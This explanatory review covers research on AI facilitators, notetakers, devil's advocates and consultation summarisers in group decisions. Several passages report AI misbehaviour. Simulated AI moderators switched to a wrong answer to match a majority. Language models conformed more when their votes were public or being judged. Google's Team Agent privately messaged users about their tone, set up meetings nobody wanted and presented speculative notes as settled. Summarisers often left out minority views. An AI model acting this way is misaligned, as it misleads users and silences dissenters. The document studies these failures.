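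The researchers also counted how many members of each group could have identified the best candidate from their own list and what others had mentioned. When all three could, 60% of groups without AI chose correctly, compared with 68% with a shared facilitator and 83% with private ones. When only one could, the figures were 25%, 39% and 44%. Overall, 56.5% of groups with the shared facilitator chose correctly. That figure would have been about 36% if they had done only as well as groups without AI in which the same number of members could identify the best candidate. Drawing out more facts therefore accounts for only about 3 of the 24 percentage points gained. This calculation relies on small numbers of groups, but it suggests that the AI mainly affected what people did with the facts.

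GPT-5's summaries may have been the reason. Each candidate had ten ratings of "average", "good" or "exceptional", and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each. GPT-5's prompt required it to list how many "exceptional" ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, which were the counts members needed to compare. Nearly all members of the facilitated groups saw at least one such summary. GPT-4o also kept track of pros and cons in the three-city task, but members there had no rule for turning them into a decision. This explanation is untested because Córdova and colleagues did not study the summaries separately from the nudges and counterarguments.

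GPT-5 had another advantage because the shared facilitator's prompt named the topics on which each member had private information, such as teaching or funding, though not the ratings themselves. It could therefore direct questions on each topic to the right person, whereas GPT-4o had to infer from the chat who might have something to add. A workplace facilitator could have similar information if its prompt listed people's jobs.

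Some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct, and earned a bonus, only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the success rate by making people more willing to agree, even if it didn't help anyone understand the choice. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In 11 groups with AI, no member had enough information to put A ahead, but 6 of them still chose A unanimously, compared with 1 of 8 comparable groups without AI. The researchers also excluded 48 of 186 groups, mostly because a member had not cast a final vote.

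The most important difference between the two tasks is probably what members believed at the start. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each member's list made a different candidate look best, so one member of every group had a list that pointed to the right one. In the three-city experiment, every member's list made the same wrong city look best. Zercher and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Of the 7 teams without AI that stated their preferences beforehand and chose the best pilot, Gamma, 6 had a member who already preferred Gamma. With the partly informed chatbot, all 8 successful teams had such a member.

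When a member already favours the best option, a facilitator only has to help that person get a fair hearing. Córdova and colleagues propose a harder version of their task, in which every member starts with the same wrong preference. This would show whether their facilitator can also persuade a whole group to abandon a choice that they all found convincing.

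## Voicing dissent and protecting minority views

In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the member who favoured the best candidate lost nothing by saying so. In a workplace, a dissenter may disagree with the people who decide her pay. If an AI prompts her to speak, she has to either hide her view or defend it in front of them. Designers have therefore tried letting the AI raise the objection, either as its own counterargument or on behalf of a member who sends it privately. Lee and colleagues built both versions on GPT-4o and compared them in South Korea.

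### Two routes for an objection

The counterargument version works from the public chat. GPT-4o first summarises any position that at least two of the four members share, and their reasons for it. Using a second prompt, it then drafts a message that starts by agreeing with the group and gently raises a doubt, usually as a question. Another program compares the draft with earlier messages to avoid repetition. The AI posts after every eight messages, so each person has time to give an opinion and respond to someone else's.

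The relay version adds a private channel for the junior member. The software stores her messages, and at the AI's next turn, GPT-4o rewords them and presents them as the AI's own opinion. If she has sent nothing, the AI posts its own counterargument.

| | AI counterarguments | Relayed objections |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The public chat | The public chat and the junior's private messages |
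| What the group sees | Messages labelled as coming from the AI | Messages with the same label, some of which carry the junior's point |
| Who knows the author | Everyone knows it is the AI | Only the junior knows that some of the points are hers |

Lee and colleagues deliberately mixed the two kinds of message. An ordinary anonymous suggestion box reveals that somebody disagrees, and in a group with one junior and three like-minded seniors, the seniors can easily guess who. If the AI raises objections whether or not anyone disagrees, the seniors can't tell that there is a dissenter. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), an earlier description of the design, predicted that this protection would make people in the minority feel safer and encourage them to express their views.

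Because the relay version also posts counterarguments, the experiment tests what relaying adds to them. It does not test relaying alone.

### The experiment in South Korea

The 96 participants (average age 27) formed 24 groups of four. The researchers randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior, and the chat showed these roles beside every message. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on half of the groups, describes how the researchers used payment to give the seniors power. They told seniors to expect a gift card worth 20,000 won and juniors to expect one worth 15,000. The seniors would then decide whether the junior had earned another 5,000 won, roughly $3.50. In the end, everyone received 20,000.

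Each group made two decisions by text chat, with 20 minutes for each: which employee to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Both tasks had a safe option, an ambitious one and an unattractive compromise. Seniors were told they were responsible for the company's long-term stability, while juniors were told to prove themselves with bold decisions. These instructions created the intended disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, juniors rated the ambitious option 5.96 in the first task and 5.00 in the second, compared with 4.01 and 2.78 among seniors.

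Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. Twelve groups used the counterargument version and twelve the relay version. The table shows the juniors' averages, with all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average | No AI (24 juniors) | AI counterarguments (12 juniors) | Relayed objections (12 juniors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
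| Felt they had influence | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Psychological safety here means how comfortable people felt expressing their opinions in the group. Counterarguments hardly changed it, but juniors became more satisfied and felt less marginalised. Relaying worsened all five of the juniors' ratings. The seniors' ratings changed little, and their psychological safety stayed between 5.8 and 6.2.

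The "No AI" column combines the juniors from both sets of groups, who had different starting points. According to the 2025 report, the 12 juniors in the counterargument groups averaged 3.67 for psychological safety without AI. Since the overall average was 4.25, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83. Psychological safety therefore rose from 3.67 to 4.08 with counterarguments, which was not a significant change, and fell from about 4.83 to 3.17 with relaying. Relaying looks worse when compared with this separate starting point than with the combined average.

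The result for satisfaction with the process is firmer than the one for psychological safety. In a direct comparison of the two AI versions, satisfaction differed by 2 points, more than three times the standard error. Psychological safety differed by 0.91 points, only about 1.2 times the standard error, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Psychological safety was also measured with a single question.

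Lee and colleagues report that relaying increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as they did without AI. They typed more characters, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Seniors in the relay groups also typed more, averaging 611 characters versus 537 without AI, even though they didn't know about the private channel. The channel may therefore not explain the juniors' extra typing.

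Neither version seems to have had much effect on what the groups decided. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference across all conditions. This does not mean the groups decided badly, since neither task had a correct answer and three of the four members had reason to prefer the safe option.

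Juniors were more satisfied with the counterargument version even though they usually still lost. They may have felt that the group had given their side a proper hearing. They rated the group's consideration of diverse perspectives at an average of 4.83 with counterarguments and 4.08 without AI, but this difference was not significant. It is also possible that the AI made the discussion more pleasant for juniors without making anyone take their view more seriously.

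### Why relaying backfired

In interviews, seniors said that the AI's messages carried less weight because they did not come from a person. One said, "I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior little harm when the AI had written the objection itself, but when it was relaying her own objection, she watched the group dismiss it. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for her opinion but ended up feeling "a little intimidated". Defending a relayed point in the open chat would also have risked revealing that it was hers.

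Relaying an objection through the AI could also weaken it. A junior might wait several messages for the AI's next turn, and the discussion could move on in the meantime. One junior said the AI's wording was too formal. Juniors also had to follow the public chat while deciding what to tell the AI and when. They rated time pressure at 4.92 when the AI relayed their messages and 3.92 without AI.

Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted. It was instructed to question whatever the group currently favoured, so its position could change whenever the group's did. This may have weakened its influence, because in Moscovici's theory a minority changes minds by sticking to its view.

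Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender approve a message's wording and choose when to post it, and requiring groups to respond to a counterargument before they vote. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment yet. Several participants said they might have paid more attention to messages that seemed to come from a person. But in a group this small, if the AI announced that a member disagreed, the seniors would know who it was. A larger group might make it easier to present an objection as a person's without revealing whose it is, since more people could have written it.

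The results may not carry over to real workplaces, because the participants were strangers and the juniors risked only a few dollars. Lee and colleagues think relaying could still be useful where people face severe punishment for open dissent, but they advise against making it the default.

### Assigned and genuine dissenters

Groups have long tried to avoid hasty agreement by asking one member to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant believed she was exchanging arguments with others, but the researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the supposed group members agreed with her that the award should be low.

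In some groups, a third person argued for a high award. Some participants learned that this was the person's real opinion, and others that the person was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were identical. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more reasons for their original position instead of considering the question from other angles.

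One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the view they argued for, one known to hold the opposite view, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The genuine dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with. Even the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position was less effective, so being assigned to disagree seems to weaken dissent by itself.

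An AI devil's advocate is also assigned to disagree, and everyone in the Korean groups knew that its messages came from a machine. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic, arguing in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making any member feel unsafe. The claim about safety is plausible, since people who play devil's advocate may worry about being accepted by the group, and no member has to take that risk if software plays the role. The claim that the opposition is genuine is less convincing, because the model objects only when its prompt tells it to.

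Dissent can also help people who already disagree with the majority. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to the majority "actually liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong. The students in Asch's experiments also conformed less when someone else broke the majority's unanimity.

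This distinction would explain the Korean results if AI counterarguments can make a dissenter feel less alone without making the majority reconsider. One junior said the AI's objections made her feel she was not the only one who stood out. Juniors in the counterargument groups also felt less marginalised, but most decisions still matched the seniors' preferences. Testing this explanation would require groups in which a person makes the same objections as the AI, which the Korean experiment did not include.

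### Other tests of AI devil's advocates

Chiang and colleagues tested whether an AI devil's advocate could help groups decide when to trust another AI model. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and members saw the model's prediction before each discussion. The model was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such cases out of its training data.

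The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's models. It argued against the majority in some groups and against the prediction in others. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Arguing against the majority did not significantly change how well groups judged when to rely on the prediction. Arguing against the prediction throughout the discussion improved their judgement, mainly for the kinds of defendants that the training data covered.

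The groups with this second kind of devil's advocate made the most accurate decisions, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. In the Korean experiment, counterarguments raised satisfaction but showed little sign of changing decisions. So how people feel about a discussion is a poor guide to whether dissent improved the decision.

In groups with Córdova and colleagues' GPT-5 facilitator, most members saw at least one devil's advocate message. These groups made better decisions, but the facilitator also sent summaries and nudges, so it is unclear how much the dissent contributed.

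The experiment also provides little evidence that the objections sustained disagreement. After adjusting for how much each group wrote, the researchers found that groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate than groups without one. The bonus for a unanimous correct vote may partly explain this. Reaching agreement was useful in that task, but on a question of values, the same tendency could lead people to stop defending minority views they still hold.

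### Does the mediator conform too?

An AI that helps a group weigh its arguments could give in to the majority. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulations where every group member was an AI agent. The simulations show how models respond to a majority of other models, but they didn't test how an AI would treat a group of people.

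In one simulation, ten agents discussed a false news story over five rounds. Seven relied on popular news outlets, which had spread the story, and three checked specialist sources, which had corrected it. An AI summariser read their judgements and decided whether the story was true. Although it had no instruction to follow the majority, it wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. The size of the majority may not fully explain this, since the agents who believed the story also stressed how well known and popular their sources were.

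The other simulation was about a smartphone that overheated and drained its battery. Agents acting as analysts read customer reviews and wanted to slow down the processor. Agents acting as engineers found a software fault and wanted to fix it with an update, which was the correct solution. An AI moderator heard both sides and chose between the two solutions. Huang and colleagues varied which side had the majority, seven agents to three, and which solution the moderator favoured at the start. They ran each combination four times.

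When the moderator started with the correct solution but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to the wrong one in all four runs. When it started with the wrong solution and faced seven engineers and three analysts, it switched to the correct one in three of four runs. The correct diagnosis was the same in both cases, so the moderator seems to have responded to how many agents supported each side. But each extra engineer also sent another message explaining the fault, and the moderator may have treated these messages as evidence. Eight runs are too few to measure the size of the effect.

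Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, came closer to separating social pressure from evidence. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that everyone it had asked preferred the other. The model then voted. The researchers repeated each version of the test 120 times.

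Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the prompt said everyone would see their names and votes than when the ballot was secret. GPT-5.1 did not, but its conformity rose sharply when the prompt added that the vote would affect how others evaluated it later. Telling models they would keep working with the same people also clearly increased conformity in four of the six. None of these changes gave a model new information about which fruit was better, so the added conformity resembles the outward compliance that Asch's students described.

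A workplace facilitator would often face all three conditions. The group can see what it posts, users may rate it, and it may work with the same people again. However, Bito and colleagues told the models to vote as members of the group. A model told to stay neutral might behave differently, and so might models newer than these six. Designers can guard against conformity by instructing the AI always to oppose the majority, as Lee and colleagues did, but this produces assigned dissent, which Nemeth found less effective.

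## AI assistants in workplace meetings and group chats

AI often joins workplace meetings as a notetaker, software that records and transcribes the conversation and writes a summary. Bussewitz reports in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) that the summary and a to-do list can be ready within seconds of the end of an hour-long video call. The practice is spreading. The roughly 22,000 users of Roam, a virtual office product, recorded 22% of their online calls in January 2026, up from 12% a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *This meeting is being recorded. Did you know?* (2026).

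An AI notetaker can affect whose views count after a meeting, even though it doesn't speak during the discussion, because colleagues may treat its summary as the record of what people said and agreed to do.

### From speech to record

Suppose a notetaker records the promotion meeting, in which the junior speaks least of the four members. The software first transcribes the audio. Confluence (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, points out that changing "does" to "doesn't" can alter the meaning of a decision. If the junior says that the seniors' candidate doesn't have enough experience and the transcript has "does", her objection becomes an endorsement. The language model that writes the summary can compensate for some transcription errors, as *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes. But if it relies on the rest of the conversation to do so, it may be worst at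 correcting a remark that contradicts what everyone else said.

The software also has to work out who said what. If it attributes a junior employee's objection to a senior colleague, the objection may carry more weight, but the junior employee gets no credit for it. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that summarizes what each speaker said in one short sentence and lets people correct attributions during the meeting, when they can still remember who said what.

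The model then selects the small part of the transcript to keep. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* specified summaries of about 200 words. At 170 words a minute, the promotion meeting produces about 6,800 words, so a 200-word summary would be about 3% as long as the transcript. If the model divided the summary in proportion to speaking time, the junior would get 20 words. It could also drop her objection as a detail, or give it several sentences because it was the only disagreement.

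*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists errors that models make when they summarise conversations. The models miss remarks, change their meaning, or report things nobody said. They also add explanations, such as a reason the speaker never gave for a remark. If a summary said the junior had doubts because she was new, readers would have a reason to ignore those doubts. The list comes from conversations between one person and an AI assistant, so it doesn't show how common these errors are in meetings.

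Even an accurate meeting summary can favour the winning side, because a list of decisions has little room for rejected arguments. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), people tried two kinds of recap on their own meetings. They preferred short highlights for sharing key decisions and longer, structured notes for understanding the discussion.

Many notetakers also list who agreed to do what. A project lead quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers use AI, said the AI could miss tasks that people had been given, and that colleagues were sometimes less involved in meetings because they could rely on the notes. In a survey reported in Tech.co's *Study: Nearly a Third of Workers Have Skipped Meetings With AI*, 29% of employees had skipped a meeting because they assumed AI would fill in what they missed. If the recap leaves out an objection, people who were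 absent may never learn of it. *The Fabricated Front* also points out that lower attendance leaves fewer people able to challenge the AI's account.

People can also tailor what they say to the AI summary. An executive quoted by Reworked, a trade publication, said that workers drop keywords into the conversation so that they show up in the summary. This is one person's impression, but if the practice is common, recaps will give extra weight to people who know how the software works.

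### Facilitators and group chats

The main meeting products now do more than take notes. According to Microsoft, the Facilitator agent in Teams writes notes that everyone can see during the meeting, lists decisions and open questions, and answers questions in the meeting chat. It also looks for an agenda and posts it, or prompts participants to define their goals if it finds none. A forum post, *New Facilitator agent experience in Microsoft Teams*, adds that the agent tracks tasks and gives time reminders halfway through the meeting and near the end.

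Microsoft says that any participant can edit the notes during or after the meeting. The junior could therefore restore a missing objection, although a senior could also delete it. People from outside the organisation cannot see the notes, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Teams Adds "Facilitator" AI Tool to Keep Meetings Focused & Action-Oriented*, so they cannot correct them. Microsoft also says that Facilitator can't be customised. A team that wanted minority views always recorded would have to add them by hand.

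OpenAI put an assistant into ordinary group conversations in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the assistant followed the conversation and decided when to reply. Each reply counted towards one member's usage limit, and the choice of model depended on that member's subscription, so a paying member could get an answer from a better model than a colleague in the same chat. Nobody has been able to start a new group chat since July 9, 2026, and OpenAI is making the existing ones read-only.

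Some companies sell assistants that work as "teammates" in a team's chats and documents. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as examples. These assistants can follow a team's work over time and act without being asked.

### When an assistant speaks

An assistant that speaks only when somebody addresses it rarely interrupts, but it can't help a group that hasn't noticed it has a problem. An assistant that responds to fixed triggers, such as a missing agenda or the meeting's halfway point, is predictable but takes little account of the discussion.

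*Are We On Track?* (2025), a Microsoft research project, describes an assistant that intervenes based on what people say. GPT-4 read the transcript during the meeting and posted a question if there was no clear goal after five minutes, or if the discussion seemed to have drifted from the main goal. Members could vote to discuss the question, to agree with it but carry on, or to say that the meeting was on track. The group stopped to discuss its goals only if a majority voted to.

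The weakness of this design is that the model inferred the goal from what people said. In the promotion meeting, the seniors do most of the talking, so the model might infer that the goal is to confirm their candidate and classify the junior's doubts as drift. The vote would not help her, because the seniors have three of the four votes.

An AI assistant that asks about a meeting's goals during the discussion could help junior staff who think the seniors have lost track. In one study, 15 employees watched recordings from 12 real meetings at a technology company, only four of which had clearly stated goals, and imagined how they would react to prompts like this. Junior staff said they sometimes noticed a discussion drifting but didn't feel it was their place to mention it. The study recorded opinions of the prompts but didn't test whether they improve a live meeting. *What Does Success Look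 Like?* (2025) asked about goals before the meeting instead and followed each participant through three real meetings, but it measured effectiveness by asking participants afterwards how the assistant had influenced it.

Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, an assistant with much more freedom that others at Google had built. It could join group chats, send private messages, comment on documents and schedule meetings on its own initiative. More than 20 teams at the company used it over five months, and it produced over 11,000 of the 41,000 recorded messages. The researchers, who had not helped to design it, interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026, deliberately including people who liked it and people who didn't.

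Team Agent did best when the problem was visible in the pattern of messages. In a channel with 1,500 members, it asked two people who were monopolising the conversation to move to a side thread. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, Team Agent found one that an engineer had posted and nobody had noticed for a month, and the lead approved it.

Team Agent did worse at interpreting disagreements. One user described lively discussions in which people were adding points of view, and Team Agent suggested that two of them meet to sort out their differences. Another complained that someone then had to turn down a meeting that neither colleague had asked for. A facilitator that does this could end useful dissent by treating it as conflict.

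When someone asked for help, even a small reaction from Team Agent could lead colleagues to assume that the problem was being dealt with and stay silent. One user called this a "bystander effect". Team Agent also quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled, which gave extra weight to whoever had happened to write them down.

Team Agent's developers did not let it use its private conversations with members when working with the group. This protected confidences but also ruled out the kind of relay that Lee and colleagues tested in South Korea. One user wanted it to work more like a good programme manager, who can take a private concern into account without repeating it. Teams also had to work out who was in charge of it, and one member compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people.

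### What researchers have measured in working teams

Researchers seem to have measured only one of the four outcomes, participation equality, in working teams, and that evidence is weak. The experiments on conformity, minority views and decision quality used people recruited for the studies, most of them strangers to each other. The Procter & Gamble experiment involved employees but no AI mediator.

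The largest dataset comes from a vendor, Read AI, whose *Power Dynamics in Meetings* analysed 159,870 meetings over 60 days, all recorded with its own software. After adjustment for the number of people present from each group, managers spoke only about 3% more than other staff, and women about 9% more than men. Read AI suggests that people share time more evenly when they know software is measuring them, but it had no comparison meetings without AI, and it acknowledges that its customers may have already run more balanced meetings. Averages can also hide imbalances within individual meetings. If a manager dominated half the meetings and another employee dominated the other half, the two groups would have equal averages.

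The same data also count against the explanation. In hybrid meetings, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as remote participants, even though the AI recorded these meetings too.

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested a GPT-4o-mini agent in a small experiment and then in a company. After a meeting, the agent asked each member for feedback. Before the next one, it passed the feedback on anonymously, then asked the recipient to set a goal, such as letting others speak, and to recall a time when they had failed to do so. The idea is that people change their behaviour when they notice that it conflicts with their values.

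In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups of friends or colleagues held an ordinary meeting, then talked to the agent and held a second meeting. The second meeting scored better on four of five measures of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median rating of how much the agent had influenced people's participation rose from 0.13 to 0.75. Speaking time also seemed more balanced, but the difference was not significant in either statistical test (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15). Because the ordinary meeting always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement, although the groups did a different task each time.

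The field study covered ten people at a consulting firm with about 60 employees. Ratings of the agent's influence rose from 0.50 to 0.63, which was not significant, and ratings of meeting quality did not measurably improve. Most people declined to give feedback and used the agent to reflect on their own behaviour instead. Junior staff saw more benefit than senior staff, who already found it easier to criticise others. Most of the meetings had only two people, where anonymous feedback could only have come from the other person.

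The better ratings in the laboratory could also reflect the "illusion of inclusion" seen with other AI facilitators. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested an AI co-host that failed to make meetings more inclusive. When the AI told one host that some people had not felt comfortable speaking, the host still believed the meeting had been inclusive. The study suggests people feel little social pressure to do what an AI asks. The same illusion also makes it hard to interpret an earlier experiment described by Schumann and colleagues, in which 85% of participants agreed that information from a chatbot had made their group's decisions stronger.

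Feedback during a discussion may work better. In *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025), 54 people worked on Slack in teams of three, and some teams had an AI that sent feedback to individual members and to the whole team. In preliminary results, the teams with feedback had longer discussions, involved more members and performed better. But the laboratory tasks lasted only ten minutes each, too short to show whether colleagues would start to ignore the messages.

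No field study appears to have tested whether AI recaps change what people remember from a meeting or whether people complete their tasks. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) found that people engage less with the material when AI does more of their note-taking. This is some reason to expect them to remember less too, but a written recap might make up for it.

### Candour on the record

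People may also say less when they know software is recording them. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a survey of automotive engineers, most of the 41 who answered would agree to a recording if the company deleted it after producing the minutes. Twelve replies mentioned concerns about personal or confidential data, and only four described recording as inhibiting open discussion. These answers describe what people expect, and the promise of deletion probably made them more willing to be recorded.

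*Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools* (Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, 2023) draws on interviews with 50 American, Chinese and German employees, which produced arguments that AI analysis of meetings could either reduce or increase psychological safety. An accurate record can protect a junior employee if a senior colleague later claims her idea, but it also preserves remarks she might regret.

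Workers may also hold back if they understand that AI could use their knowledge to strengthen their employer's position. A working paper described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute includes a randomised experiment, which found that people with this understanding may change how much they share. The experiment was about work data in general, so the effect in meetings could be larger or smaller.

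The interviews about Team Agent give the most direct evidence from working teams. Some users were shocked when it messaged people privately about their tone, in one case after taking a sarcastic joke seriously. One said they now felt a "need to be super positive all the time". Another suspected that the team was using its group chat less. These are individual accounts, and the study did not compare how openly people wrote before and after they started using Team Agent. Eight of the 17 people interviewed had used it for a month or less, so some of the discomfort may fade.

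Some users had already started separate chats without the AI, including for sensitive discussions about hiring. This may let the people in the new chat speak candidly again, but a junior colleague who isn't invited can no longer read the discussion or object to it.

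## Summarising many opinions in public consultations

People who attended a meeting can notice if the recap leaves something out. This is harder in a public consultation, because thousands of people write to the government separately and officials may read little more than a summary. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. In France, an AI tool sorted the 1.9 million online submissions to the 2019 national debate into groups.

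### From comments to a report

Without AI, analysts usually read a sample of the responses and list the common themes. They then read every response, mark which themes it contains, and report how often each theme came up. AI can do any of these steps. An organiser can also skip them by pasting all the responses into a language model and asking for a summary.

A rare opinion can be lost at any stage. Suppose 2,000 people respond to a plan to license cosmetic clinics, and ten of them warn that clinics on small islands could not afford the licence. A random sample of 200 responses would contain one of these warnings on average, but about 35% of samples would contain none, and the analysts would then not create a theme for the warning. If they did notice it, they might merge it with general complaints about cost. Software might later assign some of the ten responses to the wrong theme. A theme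 with so few mentions would also rank near the bottom, so the person or model drafting the report might cut it.

This matters because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number who make a point is a poor guide to how many others agree with it. An official deciding whether to exempt the islands needs to know about the problem even if only ten people mentioned it.

### Where views went missing in Scotland

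The UK government's AI team has built a tool called Consult, which follows the analysts' steps. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested their team's tool on a real consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. The consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*).

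Consult looks for themes in all the responses, which avoids the sampling problem. It produces a long list of themes for each question and condenses it into a short one. Four Scottish Government experts revised the short lists over several rounds. A language model then assigned themes to each response, and six experts checked the assignments, typically spending 23 seconds on a response.

The experts left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement. This score combines the share of Consult's themes that the expert accepted with the share of the expert's themes that Consult found. If Consult assigns one theme and the expert keeps it and adds another, the score is 0.67. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult's agreement with the experts was almost as high. But the Scottish experts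 started from Consult's answers, so they may have accepted some themes they would not have chosen themselves.

Makinson and colleagues consider the ranking of themes the main influence on policy recommendations, and correcting the errors hardly changed it. However, the ranking is a poor test for rare views, because Consult can miss half the responses on the rarest theme without changing its rank. In the one question for which the evaluation gives detailed counts, Consult found only five of the ten responses that experts assigned to the rarest theme, but the theme ranked tenth either way. In that question, Consult found 81% of the mentions that experts identified for the five most common themes and 70% for the other five.

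Some views had no matching theme. The experts used the label "Other" 793 times, whereas Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where the experts added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult may have missed some people's unusual arguments and recorded them as giving no reason. But not every added "Other" was a missed opinion, since the experts sometimes used it for a generally negative response or because they had overlooked an existing theme.

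When the experts went back to responses marked "Other", they often found a suitable theme on Consult's original long list. Many of the missing views had therefore been dropped when the list was shortened, before the model sorted any responses. The experts concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. Makinson and colleagues suggest starting from the long list in future, although the experts found even the short list exhausting to revise.

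The UK Government has announced that it will soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response. Officials will instead use a dashboard to review the themes and how Consult sorted the responses. This would save a lot of time, but the experts in Scotland discovered the missing themes by reading individual responses, and checking only a random sample could miss rare views again. Reading every response labelled "No Reason Given" would be a quicker safeguard. In Scotland that was 1,086 responses, or about seven hours' work at 23 seconds each.

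### Testing summaries against individual opinions

Consult's evaluation covers sorting responses but not writing a summary. The largest test of summaries is DeliberationBank, a dataset described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers asked ten questions, each to a different group of 300 Americans, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether tariffs would help or harm the United States, and the rest were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

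Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

| Criterion | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | Whether the summary reflected their own view |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gave |
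| Neutrality | Whether it was balanced |
| Policy approval | Whether they would want policymakers to use it |

The raters also compared the summary with another one on the same question. None of them had written the opinions that the models summarised, so a low rating for representativeness could mean that nobody in the original group had shared the rater's view, rather than that the model had left it out.

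The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on most of the ratings to predict how somebody with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then had 18 language models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions on each question. DeliberationJudge scored every summary from 0 to 1 against each opinion it summarised. This solves the problem with the human ratings, but the scores are predictions of how people would rate the summaries.

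The 18 models' average scores across the four criteria ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. Eleven models did better on two-sided questions than on open-ended ones, probably because two positions are easier to cover than many different experiences.

Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger collections. But 100 opinions may already include most of the common views, in which case the next 200 would change a short summary very little. Either way, the average score is a poor guide to rare opinions, because most of the opinions it covers are common.

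The order of the opinions seems to matter less. The paper's experiment found no consistent effect, although its introduction mentions "order bias". When GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, they represented opinions near the beginning about as well as those near the end.

### Two kinds of minority opinion

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 responses on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. First, they counted everyone who, when asked, said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they used software to convert each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, so that similar opinions are close together. They selected the opinions with few close neighbours among those on the same side of the tariff question or on the same topic within the AI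 question.

Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well than other opinions:

| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People said their own view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These gaps are on the scale from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale that people used, 0.08 is about 0.6 points and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point.

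The researchers repeated the software test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036. When they picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001, so the size of the group does not explain the result. The gap was similar for all the models, between 0.031 and 0.040, so an organiser couldn't expect to solve the problem by switching between them.

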